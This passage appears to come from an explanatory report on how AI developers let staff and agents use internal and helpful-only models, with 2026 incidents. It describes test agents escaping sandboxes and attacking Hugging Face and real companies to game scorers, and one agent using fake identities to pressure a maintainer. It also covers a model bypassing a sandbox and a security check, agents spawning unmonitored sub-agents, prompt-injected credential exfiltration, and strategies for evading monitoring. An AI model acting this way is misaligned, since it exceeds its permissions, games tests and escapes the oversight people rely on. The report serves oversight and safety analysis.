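| **Misuse protections while the model runs** | Yes | Not selected | Same answer |
| **Helpful-only models only for staff who apply with a research need, for a limited time** | Yes | Not selected | Same answer |
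| **Logs of all use, kept at least 30 days** | Yes | Yes | Same answer |
| **Analysis of all internal use for abnormal activity** | Yes | Not selected | Same answer |
| **Live monitoring that edits or replaces suspicious outputs** | Yes | Not selected | Same answer |

Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, reported less stringent requirements for internal use but selected every safeguard on the list. Both answers can be true because a company can test a model lightly before staff get it and still monitor staff closely afterwards. A single question about "weaker safeguards" can therefore mislead.

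xAI's answers support the critics most directly, because it reported no formal requirements and only one safeguard, the logs. Leaving a box blank doesn't prove that a protection was absent, though. The question was about what the company requires, and some teams may do more than that.

OpenAI gave the least complete answer. The company said that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one. It gave no other requirement, so its answer does not show which of the listed safeguards, if any, it required for the models its staff were using at the time.

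The Future of Life Institute repeated the questions in November 2025, and this time Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took part. Some companies skipped some questions. OpenAI again referred to its Critical level, but it said clearly that external safety tests finished after broad internal deployment. Another company said its external tests finished before such deployment. A third said this was true only of its external tests on hacking, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and how well a model understands its own situation.

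OpenAI's answer on timing confirms part of METR's January 2025 warning, that employees may use a model widely before outsiders have finished testing it. OpenAI could still have tested the model itself before employees used it widely.

The other companies' answers on requirements differed widely. One reported no formal requirements, as xAI had in July. Another said that it "requires the same risk management effort" for internal and external deployment. This answer comes closest to saying that staff get the same protection as the public, but a company could put as much effort into assessing an internal tool as a public one and still decide that the internal tool needs fewer classifiers.

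At least two companies said they restrict helpful-only models to staff with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. This fits Anthropic's statement that its staff do not generally use such models for everyday work. One company chose none of the listed safeguards and wrote that its approach depends on "product surface, classifier and harm type, and use case". That may well be the most realistic answer, but it is too general for outsiders to check.

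All of these answers are the companies' own accounts from 2025, and the models that staff use have changed a great deal since.

### How firm each statement is

The table sorts the statements by how strongly they commit a company. A statement is "binding" if it sets a rule for the company without hedges such as "may" or "aim to". The company can still change the rule, although some laws now require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

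| Kind of statement | What the company has said | What it means for staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding rule** | OpenAI: Critical models need safeguards during development | Covers internal use, but OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no such model |
| | Meta: development stops if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | Would probably end most internal use |
| | Anthropic: risk reports cover internal models with much greater misalignment or automated-research risks | Requires disclosure but no particular filter |
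| **Stated intention** | Anthropic: developers should guard against malicious insiders once AI can automate research | A recommendation that becomes a commitment only in certain competitive situations |
| | xAI: thresholds and procedures it "may utilize" | No firm requirement |
| **Description of practice** | Anthropic: misuse screening runs "heavily but not universally" on internal traffic | Much internal use is screened, with gaps of unknown size |
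| **Survey answer** | xAI, July 2025: no formal requirements for internal deployment | Only logging reported as required |
| | Zhipu, July 2025: less stringent requirements than for release | Five safeguards reported as required during use |
| | OpenAI, November 2025: external tests finished after broad internal deployment | Staff may use a model before outside testing is complete |
| **Silence** | Anthropic: the current policy does not name employees as covered users | The explicit promise of 2024 and 2025 is gone |
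| | OpenAI: no survey answer on safeguards for staff below the Critical level | Outsiders cannot tell from the survey which ones apply |

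## Why do researchers need models that do not refuse?

Researchers use helpful-only models mainly to measure dangerous capabilities. They ask a model hazardous questions and count the correct answers. A refusal scores zero, so a model that refuses to answer can get the same score as one that doesn't know the answers.

Suppose a biology test has 100 hazardous questions and a model can answer 80 of them correctly. It refuses 60 of those 80, and 15 of the 20 it would have got wrong.

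| | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Same model without refusals | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The ordinary model scores 20, a quarter of what it would score if it never refused. A developer that relied on this score might decide that the model needs only light protection. But someone who stole the weights and trained the refusals away, or found a jailbreak that worked on every question, would have a model that scores 80.

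Counting the refusals separately doesn't solve the problem. The testers would see 20 correct answers and 75 refusals, so they would know only that the model could answer somewhere between 20 and 95 of the questions. That range covers both a fairly harmless model and a very dangerous one.

Refusals also distort comparisons. A weaker model that can answer only 30 questions but never refuses would score 30 and look more dangerous than a stronger model whose refusals bring its score below 30. Similarly, one model's score may fall between two stages of training because it has learned to refuse, not because it knows less. Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, alongside snapshots with safety training.

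The score of 20 is still a useful estimate of what someone gets from the model without a jailbreak, so a developer needs both numbers.

### Other research that refusals get in the way of

A classifier that checks a model's answers needs many examples of dangerous answers to learn what they look like. An ordinary model would refuse most requests for such examples. Experts could write them by hand, but much more slowly. Anthropic therefore uses reduced-refusal models to produce training data for its classifiers.

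Anthropic also uses these models to play dangerous users in its automated audits. If the scenario calls for a user who knows how to make a toxin, a model with normal refusals may drop the role or write something too vague to be convincing. The researchers would then learn little about how the tested model treats a real expert.

Helpful-only models are also useful for testing safeguards. Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests to a product. The classifier blocks 900, and the model refuses 90 of the remaining 100 and answers the other 10. The product looks 99% secure, but a jailbreak that defeated the refusals would let all 100 through. If the testers put a helpful-only model behind the same classifier, they see all 100 of the classifier's failures and can work out which kinds of request it misses.

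Some research on training requires a model that behaves badly, not just one that complies. To study what happens to a model whose training tasks reward cheating, Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 flawed training environments (tasks with automatic scoring) that its researchers had found in their real training work. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

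Before this training, the same model did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to wider harm, at least in simulations. To get that evidence, the researchers had to make a model that nobody would want to release.

### Who needs these models, and where?

All of this work is narrow, so it justifies giving a few people access to models that do not refuse, for a limited time and on isolated systems. A small team can run a set of biology questions in days or weeks, on machines with no connection to the company's code. A model that plays a malicious user has to exchange text with another model, but it doesn't have to edit anyone's files. When the test is over, the team can give up its access until the next one.

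Researchers' need for models that do not refuse does not justify using them for general office work or coding. An engineer fixing a bug does not need a model that will explain how to culture a pathogen. A coding agent can also change files and run commands, so a model that complies with nearly every instruction is more dangerous in that role than in a question-and-answer test.

Anthropic makes roughly this distinction when it says it does not "generally" use such models in Claude Code or for ordinary advice. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and Anthropic doesn't list any.

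Cybersecurity tests are harder to keep this narrow. To measure how well a model can hack, researchers have to remove the protections that would normally stop it and give it tools, a target and many hours to work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed that agents in such tests had reached real systems.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The models under test included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests and left out the classifiers that its products use, in order to estimate the models' maximum ability.

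The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and had no direct access to the internet. But they could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted, which did have internet access. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and got online through it. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

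Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in total, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

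According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of them. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents were already confident that their task was impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had misunderstood how OpenAI's version worked, and the attack did not improve their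 scores.

Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, which met one of the conditions above. This made little difference, because a few people can start a very large test. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and the isolation had to hold against all of them.

OpenAI also missed a chance to stop the test earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue.

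### Anthropic finds four cases of its own

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for break-ins. It found three in July and a fourth in August, all in exercises that the same outside company had built. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that company was Irregular, which specialises in such tests.

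The models in the first three cases ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring, but they kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only models. These cases are therefore evidence about removing the protections around a model, but a poor guide to how a model without refusals would behave.

The agents didn't have to break out of anything, because the test environment was mistakenly online, although their prompts said that it wasn't. Their task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The four cases went as follows:

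- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the library removed it, about an hour later. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.
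- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case with the same testing company, Irregular. An OpenAI model broke into a real website because the site shared a name with a fictional target and the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

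In July, Anthropic called its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because, it said, the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers took the outputs that Mythos 5 saw during its incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was reckless in pursuit of its task.

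The same researchers tested how well an instruction could restrain the model. They replayed parts of the incident with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. A rule given at the start of a run lasting many hours might therefore do little on its own.

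Anthropic was slow to notice the incidents. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest of the first three went undetected for roughly three months. The January case, which Anthropic found after those three, went unnoticed for about seven months. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year.

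That figure would help settle how risky internal use is, but Anthropic's later search doesn't fully provide it. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, including those from hacking tests, other tests, training runs, and agents that work for other agents. It found no other case of similar severity. That finding doesn't cover less serious cases, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of its employees' everyday use it searched.

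### A British test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, so there was no sandbox failure. It also switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers, which it could do as a trusted tester.

AISI tested seven models on simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs. Those nine runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

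In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

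Mistakes in some prompts made the task look impossible without going outside the permitted area. These mistakes can't fully explain the violations, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It writes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

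### Would the missing safeguards have prevented this?

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their ordinary safeguards against records of the incidents. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the classifiers that check an agent's actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. Its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI was already using such monitors on most of its employees' coding agents, but not on this test.

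OpenAI's hundredfold difference is striking because a system prompt is a light safeguard. It suggests that part of a public product's good behaviour comes from the setting where the model runs, and that staff who use the bare model may not get that part. The result comes from one hacking test, so the effect in office work could be much smaller.

These are the companies' own findings. Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurances without the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR access to the others for an independent investigation.

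Developers can't switch all the safeguards back on, because a classifier that blocks hacking would also block the hacking test, and the result would understate the model's ability, as in the biology example. Researchers can instead add a safeguard that lets an agent attack only the practice target. After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This model-behaviour safeguard does part of the job of the misuse safeguards, which stay off.

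Monitors like these also have weaknesses. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 case. The monitor had read the reasoning and accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. The live monitors that can block an action caught such behaviour reliably.

### New rules for testing with reduced safeguards

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests while it made these changes. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and says that it follows them internally. Anthropic asks testers to do the following:

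- Run the test in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close human supervision.
- Make sure that the task has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when it doesn't.
- Spell out what the agent may attack, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
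- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Most of these practices address something that went wrong over the summer. For example, the rule about solvable tasks would have removed much of the pressure on OpenAI's agents, and the advice on wording deals with the false statement in Anthropic's prompts. Checking that a task has a solution may be hard, because the most informative tests are often ones that no model has passed yet.

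The practices apply where partners run hacking tests with their own agents or sandboxes, not to customers who use a model with its safeguards on. Anthropic is writing a companion set of practices for the trusted partners who use Mythos 5.

By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model, and it moved the weights to restricted storage. It now requires OpenAI-run monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning where the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

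AISI now requires its researchers to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable.

Better-behaved models would reduce the dependence on all these controls, and newer models have improved somewhat. Anthropic simulated the conditions of the incidents with a flawed hacking task. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

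## What may staff and their agents do on company systems?

The agents in the summer's hacking tests broke into systems that nobody meant them to reach. An agent doing ordinary work inside an AI developer often doesn't need to break in, because it has the same access as the employee who started it.

That access can include permission to read files and logs, to write (which includes changing and deleting them), and to execute programs, from a one-line test to a training job on thousands of chips.

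### From a bug report to a job on the cluster

Suppose a training run crashes at an AI company. When it restarts from its last saved state, the code that loads the data goes back too far, and the model trains on some documents twice. An engineer asks an agent to fix the bug.

| What the agent does | Permission | Could an outside customer's agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the company's repository and reads the training code and crash logs | Read | No |
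| Corrects the line that sets the restart point | Write | Only in the customer's own code |
| Runs the tests | Execute | Only on the customer's own code |
| Adds the fix to the codebase that the whole company shares | Write | No |
| Starts a short job on the company's cluster to check the fix | Execute | No |

A customer's agent can do the same kinds of work on the customer's systems. If the customer is another AI company, its agent might fix the same bug. But a customer's agent can't read or change the code that trains the developer's models, or start a job on the machines that train them.

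Staff at AI developers don't necessarily use a less restricted product than the public. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, most people who use agents at technology companies run them in a mode that skips permission checks. AI developers' staff differ from other users in what their agents can access.

A mistake in an AI developer's training code can change how its next model behaves. Mowshowitz describes two such mistakes from Anthropic's August risk report. In one, Anthropic had written training data to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour, but because of a bug, the data also taught the model to behave badly. Anthropic caught this and restarted the training from before the error. In the other, misconfigured filters failed to keep transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of the training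 data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. Mowshowitz doesn't attribute either mistake to an agent, but an agent that can edit such code could make similar ones.

Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training lowers the chance, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access.

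The amount of damage depends heavily on permissions. In a hypothetical example, a cluster is running 200 jobs, each on 64 chips, and each job last saved its progress two hours ago.

- An agent that can delete only its own job can destroy 64 × 2 = 128 chip-hours of work.
- An agent that can delete anyone's job can destroy 200 × 128 = 25,600 chip-hours.

The model and the mistake could be identical in both cases.

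Permission to read files becomes dangerous when an agent can also send what it reads somewhere else. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the tool could read files freely but needed approval to change them, run commands or use the network. In February 2026, as part of a security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to copy the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

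Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped this, such as keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing connection. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier designed to detect departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect. When staff discussed the prompt on internal chat, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents also read the chat.

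### What Anthropic's staff let agents do

Anthropic wrote in the May post that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now calls that level of access "routine" and says its developers are more productive because of it.

According to its February 2026 risk report, Claude Code usually shows an employee any command not on their approved list before running it, but most users automatically approved code changes and simple commands, such as running tests. In the bug example, the agent could correct the loading code and test it before the engineer looked at anything. An agent with permission to write files can sometimes also execute code, because some editing programs run certain files automatically.

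Anthropic acknowledged that automatic approval undermines this check. It said that employees often skim or read the code anyway, but that their review of individual commands appeared weak even when they did it.

Anthropic ran only some of its agents in sandboxes, which limit the damage from actions that nobody checks. For its most widely used autonomous agents, it combined sandboxes with lists of permitted websites, access to some internal tools, and automatic monitors. Employees occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, but usually with restricted tools.

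Anthropic's firmest check was that a person had to review a change before it was merged into the shared code. A Claude model also looked for common errors, obvious security holes and changes that did something other than their stated purpose, but it could not block a change. Where appropriate, automated tests checked that new infrastructure code had not broken a security rule, for example by letting two machines that should be separate exchange traffic.

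The human review covered the large majority of significant code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. In the example, someone would probably read the fix before other people's training runs used it. The agent might still start its short test job from its own copy of the code before anyone else had read it, so review at that point protects the cluster less than it protects the codebase.

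Model weights had stronger protection. A second employee had to approve requests for access, and Anthropic limited how fast data could leave sensitive parts of its network. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic now lists ten such controls but has redacted its caveats on six, without identifying which.

In February Anthropic also expected not to give Claude Opus 4.6 more security permissions than a single insider has, unless it added further safeguards. That limit is permissive, because Anthropic's weight security is not designed to stop insiders with standing access. An agent with such an insider's full access would be in the same position, although the rule about a second person would still restrict it.

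Anthropic argued that this much access was tolerable because a catastrophe would take many steps over several days, and one agent session was too short to complete them. The agent would have to pass its plan to other sessions through code or messages, in plain text that people or monitors might read, so someone would probably notice before the damage became irreversible.

In daily use, Opus 4.6 very rarely took security-sensitive actions, such as trying to overwrite the main version of a codebase or using credentials in ways the user had not intended, though it did so slightly more often than the previous model. Anthropic found no action in real use that would have contributed significantly to a catastrophe.

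This argument relies on the limits of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's researchers said could not manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities. Staff have since had access to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Model 2. The argument also concerns catastrophes, so it provides little reassurance about smaller harms, such as lost work or leaked credentials.

### METR studies four companies from the inside

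METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an outside assessment of what agents could do with this kind of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered the four weeks from February 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

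METR also used its own tests of these models and of public ones, documents such as published system cards, and the results of a separate exercise inside Anthropic. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their unpublished information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report.

METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In the bug example, the agent has permission to start a test job. A small rogue deployment might be another job that the agent starts with the same permission, but that the engineer never asked for and doesn't know about.

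METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have made those deployments robust enough to survive serious security measures and monitoring.

80,000 Hours explains that an employee's agent usually has permission to use the employee's normal tools, including those that start cloud jobs, and that some of these jobs may fall outside the company's monitoring of agents. The agent could get roughly as much computing power as the employee. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses of this kind. He found that an agent might be able to set up enough unmonitored computing power to run one copy of a frontier model.

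An agent might take extra computing resources just to finish its task, without wanting power or freedom. Companies train models to finish tasks and often give them a limited computing budget. In one test, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model through an account that had no credit left. It noted that the scorer checked only the final output, then found a free model online and used that instead. An agent that works around a budget this way might also use spare machines without permission.

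The agents were much worse at staying hidden. Rein put together 32 strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective, and the company's best internal models could barely tell which ones would work. He estimated that a badly misaligned Claude trying to achieve anything significant would be caught within days, or weeks at most. It might plant some weaknesses in the meantime, but Anthropic would find and reverse most of them.

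The companies also differed in how they protected model weights, the most valuable target. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned to require this, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta or xAI.

80,000 Hours states the main conclusion more strongly than METR does, saying that agents at all four companies "now have" the means, motive and opportunity, where METR wrote "plausibly". METR based its conclusion on what agents had access to and how they performed in tests, which is weaker evidence than observing an agent misbehave.

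METR is frank about the limits of the pilot:

- Any company could have left without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the release of its unpublished information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise their unpublished information. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing it left out was important to its conclusions, but this was its own judgment.
- METR depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.
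- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't use the report to rank them.

These limits would tend to make the public version more favorable to the companies, so they give little reason to doubt its main warning. They give more reason to doubt the reassuring part of its conclusion, because a company with worse controls could have dropped out.

That half has also become outdated faster. METR expected that within months agents would be able to run considerably more robust rogue deployments, and it tentatively planned another round for late 2026. By July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, though in a test without the usual monitoring.

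### OpenAI pauses a persistent model

OpenAI has withdrawn a model from its own staff because of what the model did with its access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had limited the model's internal use and was monitoring it.

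In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest instructions asked entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A sandbox was supposed to prevent the model from posting there, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results.

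OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak was fairly harmless, but it shows that telling an agent to stay inside the company doesn't prevent it from leaving. Earlier models had failed to get around the sandbox and given up on submitting, so a sandbox that looks secure with one model may fail with the next.

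In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server behind an evaluation. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI says each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. The user, who wants the task finished, then decides whether to continue. Anthropic's experience with approvals suggests that people in that position may not check carefully.

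To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

- The model started another agent with its permission checks off, although it had no need to.
- When a machine it had been using disappeared, it explored other machines that belonged to its user, and tried to get into colleagues' machines without a good reason.
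- It tried to stop every process that it had permission to stop on one machine.

The model failed to get into the colleagues' machines, so a permission limit may have worked even though the monitor missed the attempt. "Low severity" seems a little generous for the command to stop every process. The command could not have affected other machines, but it did nothing only because it timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access. As of July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It gives no figures for how often the model misbehaved before or after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

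### Unmonitored agents delete jobs at Anthropic

OpenAI noticed its problems because it was monitoring a small trial, while Anthropic discovered a similar problem from the resulting damage. Anthropic describes the case in section 5.2.5 of its August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz and ai.rud.is both summarise.

An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks off, and Anthropic wasn't monitoring those either. The company found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

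Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. As ai.rud.is points out, the company can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record to check. For the same reason, outsiders can't firmly classify the case as an accident or as misalignment.

Mass deletion is also one of the easier harms to notice, because people see that their jobs are gone. If an agent had read something it shouldn't have, or changed a line of someone's code, the cluster might still have looked normal. Monitoring would have helped with both kinds of harm. For the deletion, it would have been enough to let the agent delete only the jobs it had started, so that its mistake couldn't affect other people.

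Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have blocked agents from starting with their checks off. But it also says its after-the-fact monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on clusters with very sensitive resources, and that it is working on this. Mowshowitz comments that any particular mistake this basic is unlikely, but some mistake of this kind is bound to happen.

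### Limits added since the spring

Anthropic began tightening access more widely in early April 2026, before the summer's incidents. Its security team had decided that the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual access controls and monitoring. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met their goals.

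Several of the changes that Anthropic listed at the end of August would affect the agent in the bug example:

- Fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, so the agent is less likely to inherit that access from the engineer.
- The clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, so a job that the agent starts can't normally send data out of the company.
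- Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- The most autonomous agents run in a sandbox or with classifiers that check their actions.
- Automated review covers changes to infrastructure code before they join the shared codebase.

Anthropic has also extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

The limits on outgoing traffic and standing access are probably the most valuable of these, because they work whether or not anyone is watching and whatever the agent intends. Classifiers are less reliable. In May Anthropic reported that the ones in Claude Code catch about 83% of "overeager" actions before they take effect, so about one in six gets through. The damage such an action can do depends on the agent's permissions.

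## How do developers lift filters for trusted outsiders?

Developers' filters block some customers' legitimate work. For example, a company that makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, so its questions can look a lot like a weapon-maker's. Developers exempt some of these customers from certain classifiers after checking who they are and what they need.

These checks are a standard for judging staff access. If a developer makes an outside virologist show a need before it lifts the filters, but gives the same access to any employee who wants it, the safeguards are weaker for staff in that respect.

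An exemption would save an attacker a lot of work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons despite an early set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none spent less than 33. The classifiers in Anthropic's products were smaller and may have been easier to beat, so these hours are only a rough guide.

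A customer exempt from filters still gets a model with refusal training, which may decline some requests. An employee with a helpful-only model avoids those refusals too, and so has fewer restrictions than most exempt customers.

### One applicant's route to an exemption

Suppose virologists at a vaccine company try Claude Fable 5, but it keeps passing their questions to a model that is weaker in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this happens whenever a classifier detects a sensitive biology request. In August Anthropic made the classifier more precise, and in its tests Fable 5 then passed on about 85% fewer biology requests. Most of the benefit went to people with ordinary health or study questions. Fable 5 still passes on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the virologists need an exemption to use Anthropic's best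 models for their work.

A developer first has to establish who is applying. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. OpenAI may also ask for more documents. The programme is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, so a scientist working alone could not get access through it.

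Developers then check the applicant's purpose. OpenAI requires a biology research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and Anthropic requires a legitimate business need. In November 2025 Anthropic also began to consider whether an applicant's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm, so even an honest laboratory could fail this check if its work were dangerous enough.

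The developer then looks at how well the applicant protects itself. Anthropic examines information security, and OpenAI considers biosafety and security controls. This matters because anyone who steals an exempt customer's API key, the code that lets software use the model, may also get the exemption.

Until November 19, 2025, Anthropic exempted large organisations as a whole, so approval would have let all 4,000 of the company's employees use the model without the classifiers. Anthropic now reviews the whole organisation's security but grants exemptions only to employees who "demonstrably require" them, which in this example would be the 60 scientists.

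The exemption may also leave some filtering in place. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, its current route for biologists, loosens its biology safeguards for approved users. A virologist in the programme would not necessarily get a model that helps with hacking.

Anthropic still monitors how trusted customers use its models, and it pays outside firms to search for leaked keys, especially those of organisations with exemptions. According to ai.rud.is, it is also moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a series of requests can reveal a weapons project or a hacking campaign that no single request would. Anthropic says it caught several attacks made through compromised accounts only by comparing many requests over time. Some customers have agreements that Anthropic will keep none of their data, and they may not welcome the change.

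Withdrawing an exemption should be technically simple on Anthropic's ordinary service, because Anthropic only has to switch the classifiers back on for that user. With individual exemptions, if one of the 60 scientists moves to the sales department, Anthropic can end that person's exemption without interrupting the other 59. But somebody has to tell Anthropic about the move or notice that the account's requests have changed.

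Outsiders can't judge how hard it is to pass these checks. For public safety reasons, Anthropic has redacted part of its description of the vetting, and the public criteria don't show how many applicants it turns away.

### How many people have exemptions in biology?

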